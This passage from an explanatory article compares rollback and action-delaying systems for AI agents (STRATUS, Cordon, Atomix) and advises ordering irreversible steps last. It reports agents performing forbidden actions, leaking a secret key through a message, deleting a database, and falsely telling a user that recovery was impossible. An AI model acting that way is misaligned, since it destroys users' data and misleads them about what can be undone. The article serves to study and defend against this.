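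### What undo added in tests

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on AIOpsLab and ITBench, two benchmarks that introduce faults into demonstration cloud applications. The table shows the percentage of repair problems solved with GPT-4o.

| System | AIOpsLab, 13 problems | ITBench, 18 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier agent | 46.2 | 9.2 |
| STRATUS, one attempt | 15.4 | 11.1 |
| STRATUS, retries without undo | 23.1 | 50.0 |
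| STRATUS, retries with undo | 69.2 | 50.0 |

On AIOpsLab, retries alone solved one more problem than a single attempt, and undo added another six. Without undo, each new attempt started with the changes left by the last one. On ITBench, undo made no difference. In eight of the 18 problems, restarting a component removed the fault, because the program that injected faults didn't recognise the restarted component. A restart would not have fixed a wrong setting or a broken disk.

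These are small tests of a 2024 model, and the results varied. With a little more randomness in the model's output, STRATUS solved 51% of the AIOpsLab problems. Stronger models probably need fewer attempts, so undo may raise their success rate less. The comparison counts only successful repairs and doesn't measure how much damage the undo prevented. According to *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of published studies, the evidence for rolling back agents' actions comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

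Returning to an earlier state helps only if the agent's next attempt is different. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed runs they studied. In 56 of the runs, the mistake was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again.

### Holding actions back until the end

STRATUS changes the live system and reverses the change if necessary. Two systems from 2026 avoid some reversals by delaying actions until the whole task has passed its checks.

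*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) treats everything an agent does for one task as a single transaction. The agent changes a private copy of its files, and outgoing messages and requests wait in an outbox. Cordon also records which results the agent derived from which. Suppose an agent reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and writes a Slack message based on the summary. Each call looks reasonable on its own, but the record connects the message to the key, so Cordon can stop the message before anyone receives it.

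An unprotected agent carried out a forbidden action in all 45 risky workflows. Checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14 in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers built these workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for, so its perfect score is little evidence of how well it handles other risks.

The rollback test is more informative because it shows how much ordinary tools fail to undo. After a failed step, Cordon restored the files well enough for work to continue in all 15 trials. The usual restore and reset commands of Git, a version-control tool, failed in all 15. They typically left 73 differences, mainly because Git doesn't restore files it isn't tracking. Adding a clean-up command raised the successes to 12 of 15, and the other three trials failed because Git had not restored file permissions.

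*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) sorts actions by how they can be undone. In the paper's example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation. Atomix makes the reservations immediately because it can cancel them later, perhaps for a fee. It holds the email, and if the flight booking fails, it discards the email and cancels the other reservations. Atomix also cancels an agent's transaction if another agent has changed an order since the first agent read it.

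| System | Delays | Isolates | Reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRATUS | nothing | repairs, by letting one agent write at a time | changes to cloud resources, from saved states |
| Cordon | messages and other outside actions | file changes, in a private copy | file changes, by discarding the copy |
| Atomix | emails, transfers and changes it can store up | agents that use the same resource | completed actions such as reservations, by compensating actions |

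Mohammadi and colleagues tested the delay with 500 emails that should not have gone out because the task later failed or was cancelled. Atomix sent none of them. Compensating actions alone let 400 through, since nothing can unsend an email, and restoring a checkpoint let 200 through. But when the researchers wrongly labelled the email as reversible, Atomix sent 300. The protection therefore depends on someone classifying each tool correctly. It also requires every action to go through Atomix, and Cordon has the same limit.

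If an agent delays a step, it has to continue without the result. It can finish its work before an email is sent, but it can't redirect traffic before B is promoted, because it needs to know that B accepts writes. Steps like this promotion need a tested way to undo them.

### Actions that cannot be undone

| Action | Partial remedy | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a message | a correction | the recipient has already acted on it |
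| Making a payment | a refund | fees, or a recipient who won't return the money |
| Disclosing data | new passwords and keys | other people know the private information |
| Moving a machine | moving it back | an injury, a broken part or a spill |
| Deleting the last backup | specialist data recovery, if it works | permanent loss |

An agent's judgment about which actions can be undone is unreliable. Vanlightly, a software engineer, describes a case in which an agent deleted a user's database and told the user that rollback was impossible. The user tried it anyway and recovered his data. Wrongly assuming that an action can be undone is worse. At PocketOS, the same deletion removed both the database and the backups. Engineers should therefore decide in advance which tools are irreversible and test their recovery procedures.

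Irreversible steps should come last. Suppose a plan has five steps, and each of the four reversible ones has an independent 5% chance of failing. If the irreversible step comes first and succeeds, there is about a 19% chance (1 − 0.95<sup>4</sup>) that a later step fails and the agent can't fully undo the plan. If it comes last, the agent can still undo its work when an earlier step fails. A model checker can enforce this order in every branch of a plan with a rule that no reversible step may follow an irreversible one.

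If a plan has two irreversible steps, one has to run before the other, and the second may then fail. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that if Atomix releases two held actions and the second keeps failing, it can't recall the first. Software that calls outside services can't solve this unless those services offer a way to commit together. If the two steps don't depend on each other and would do similar harm, the one more likely to fail should go first. For example, if a payment fails 5% of the time and an email fails 1% of the time, paying first leaves the job half done in about 1% of cases, while emailing first does so in about 5%.

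Engineers can sometimes postpone the irreversible step. In the runbook, they can shut A down and keep its disk for a week, which frees most of the computing power and preserves the data. Deleting A needs stricter checks than the rest of the plan. It should require a separate approval and a commit check. Because the snapshot will be the only way to recover A, someone should also restore it on a spare server before the deletion and check that nothing is missing. The snapshot has to be stored where deleting A can't affect it.
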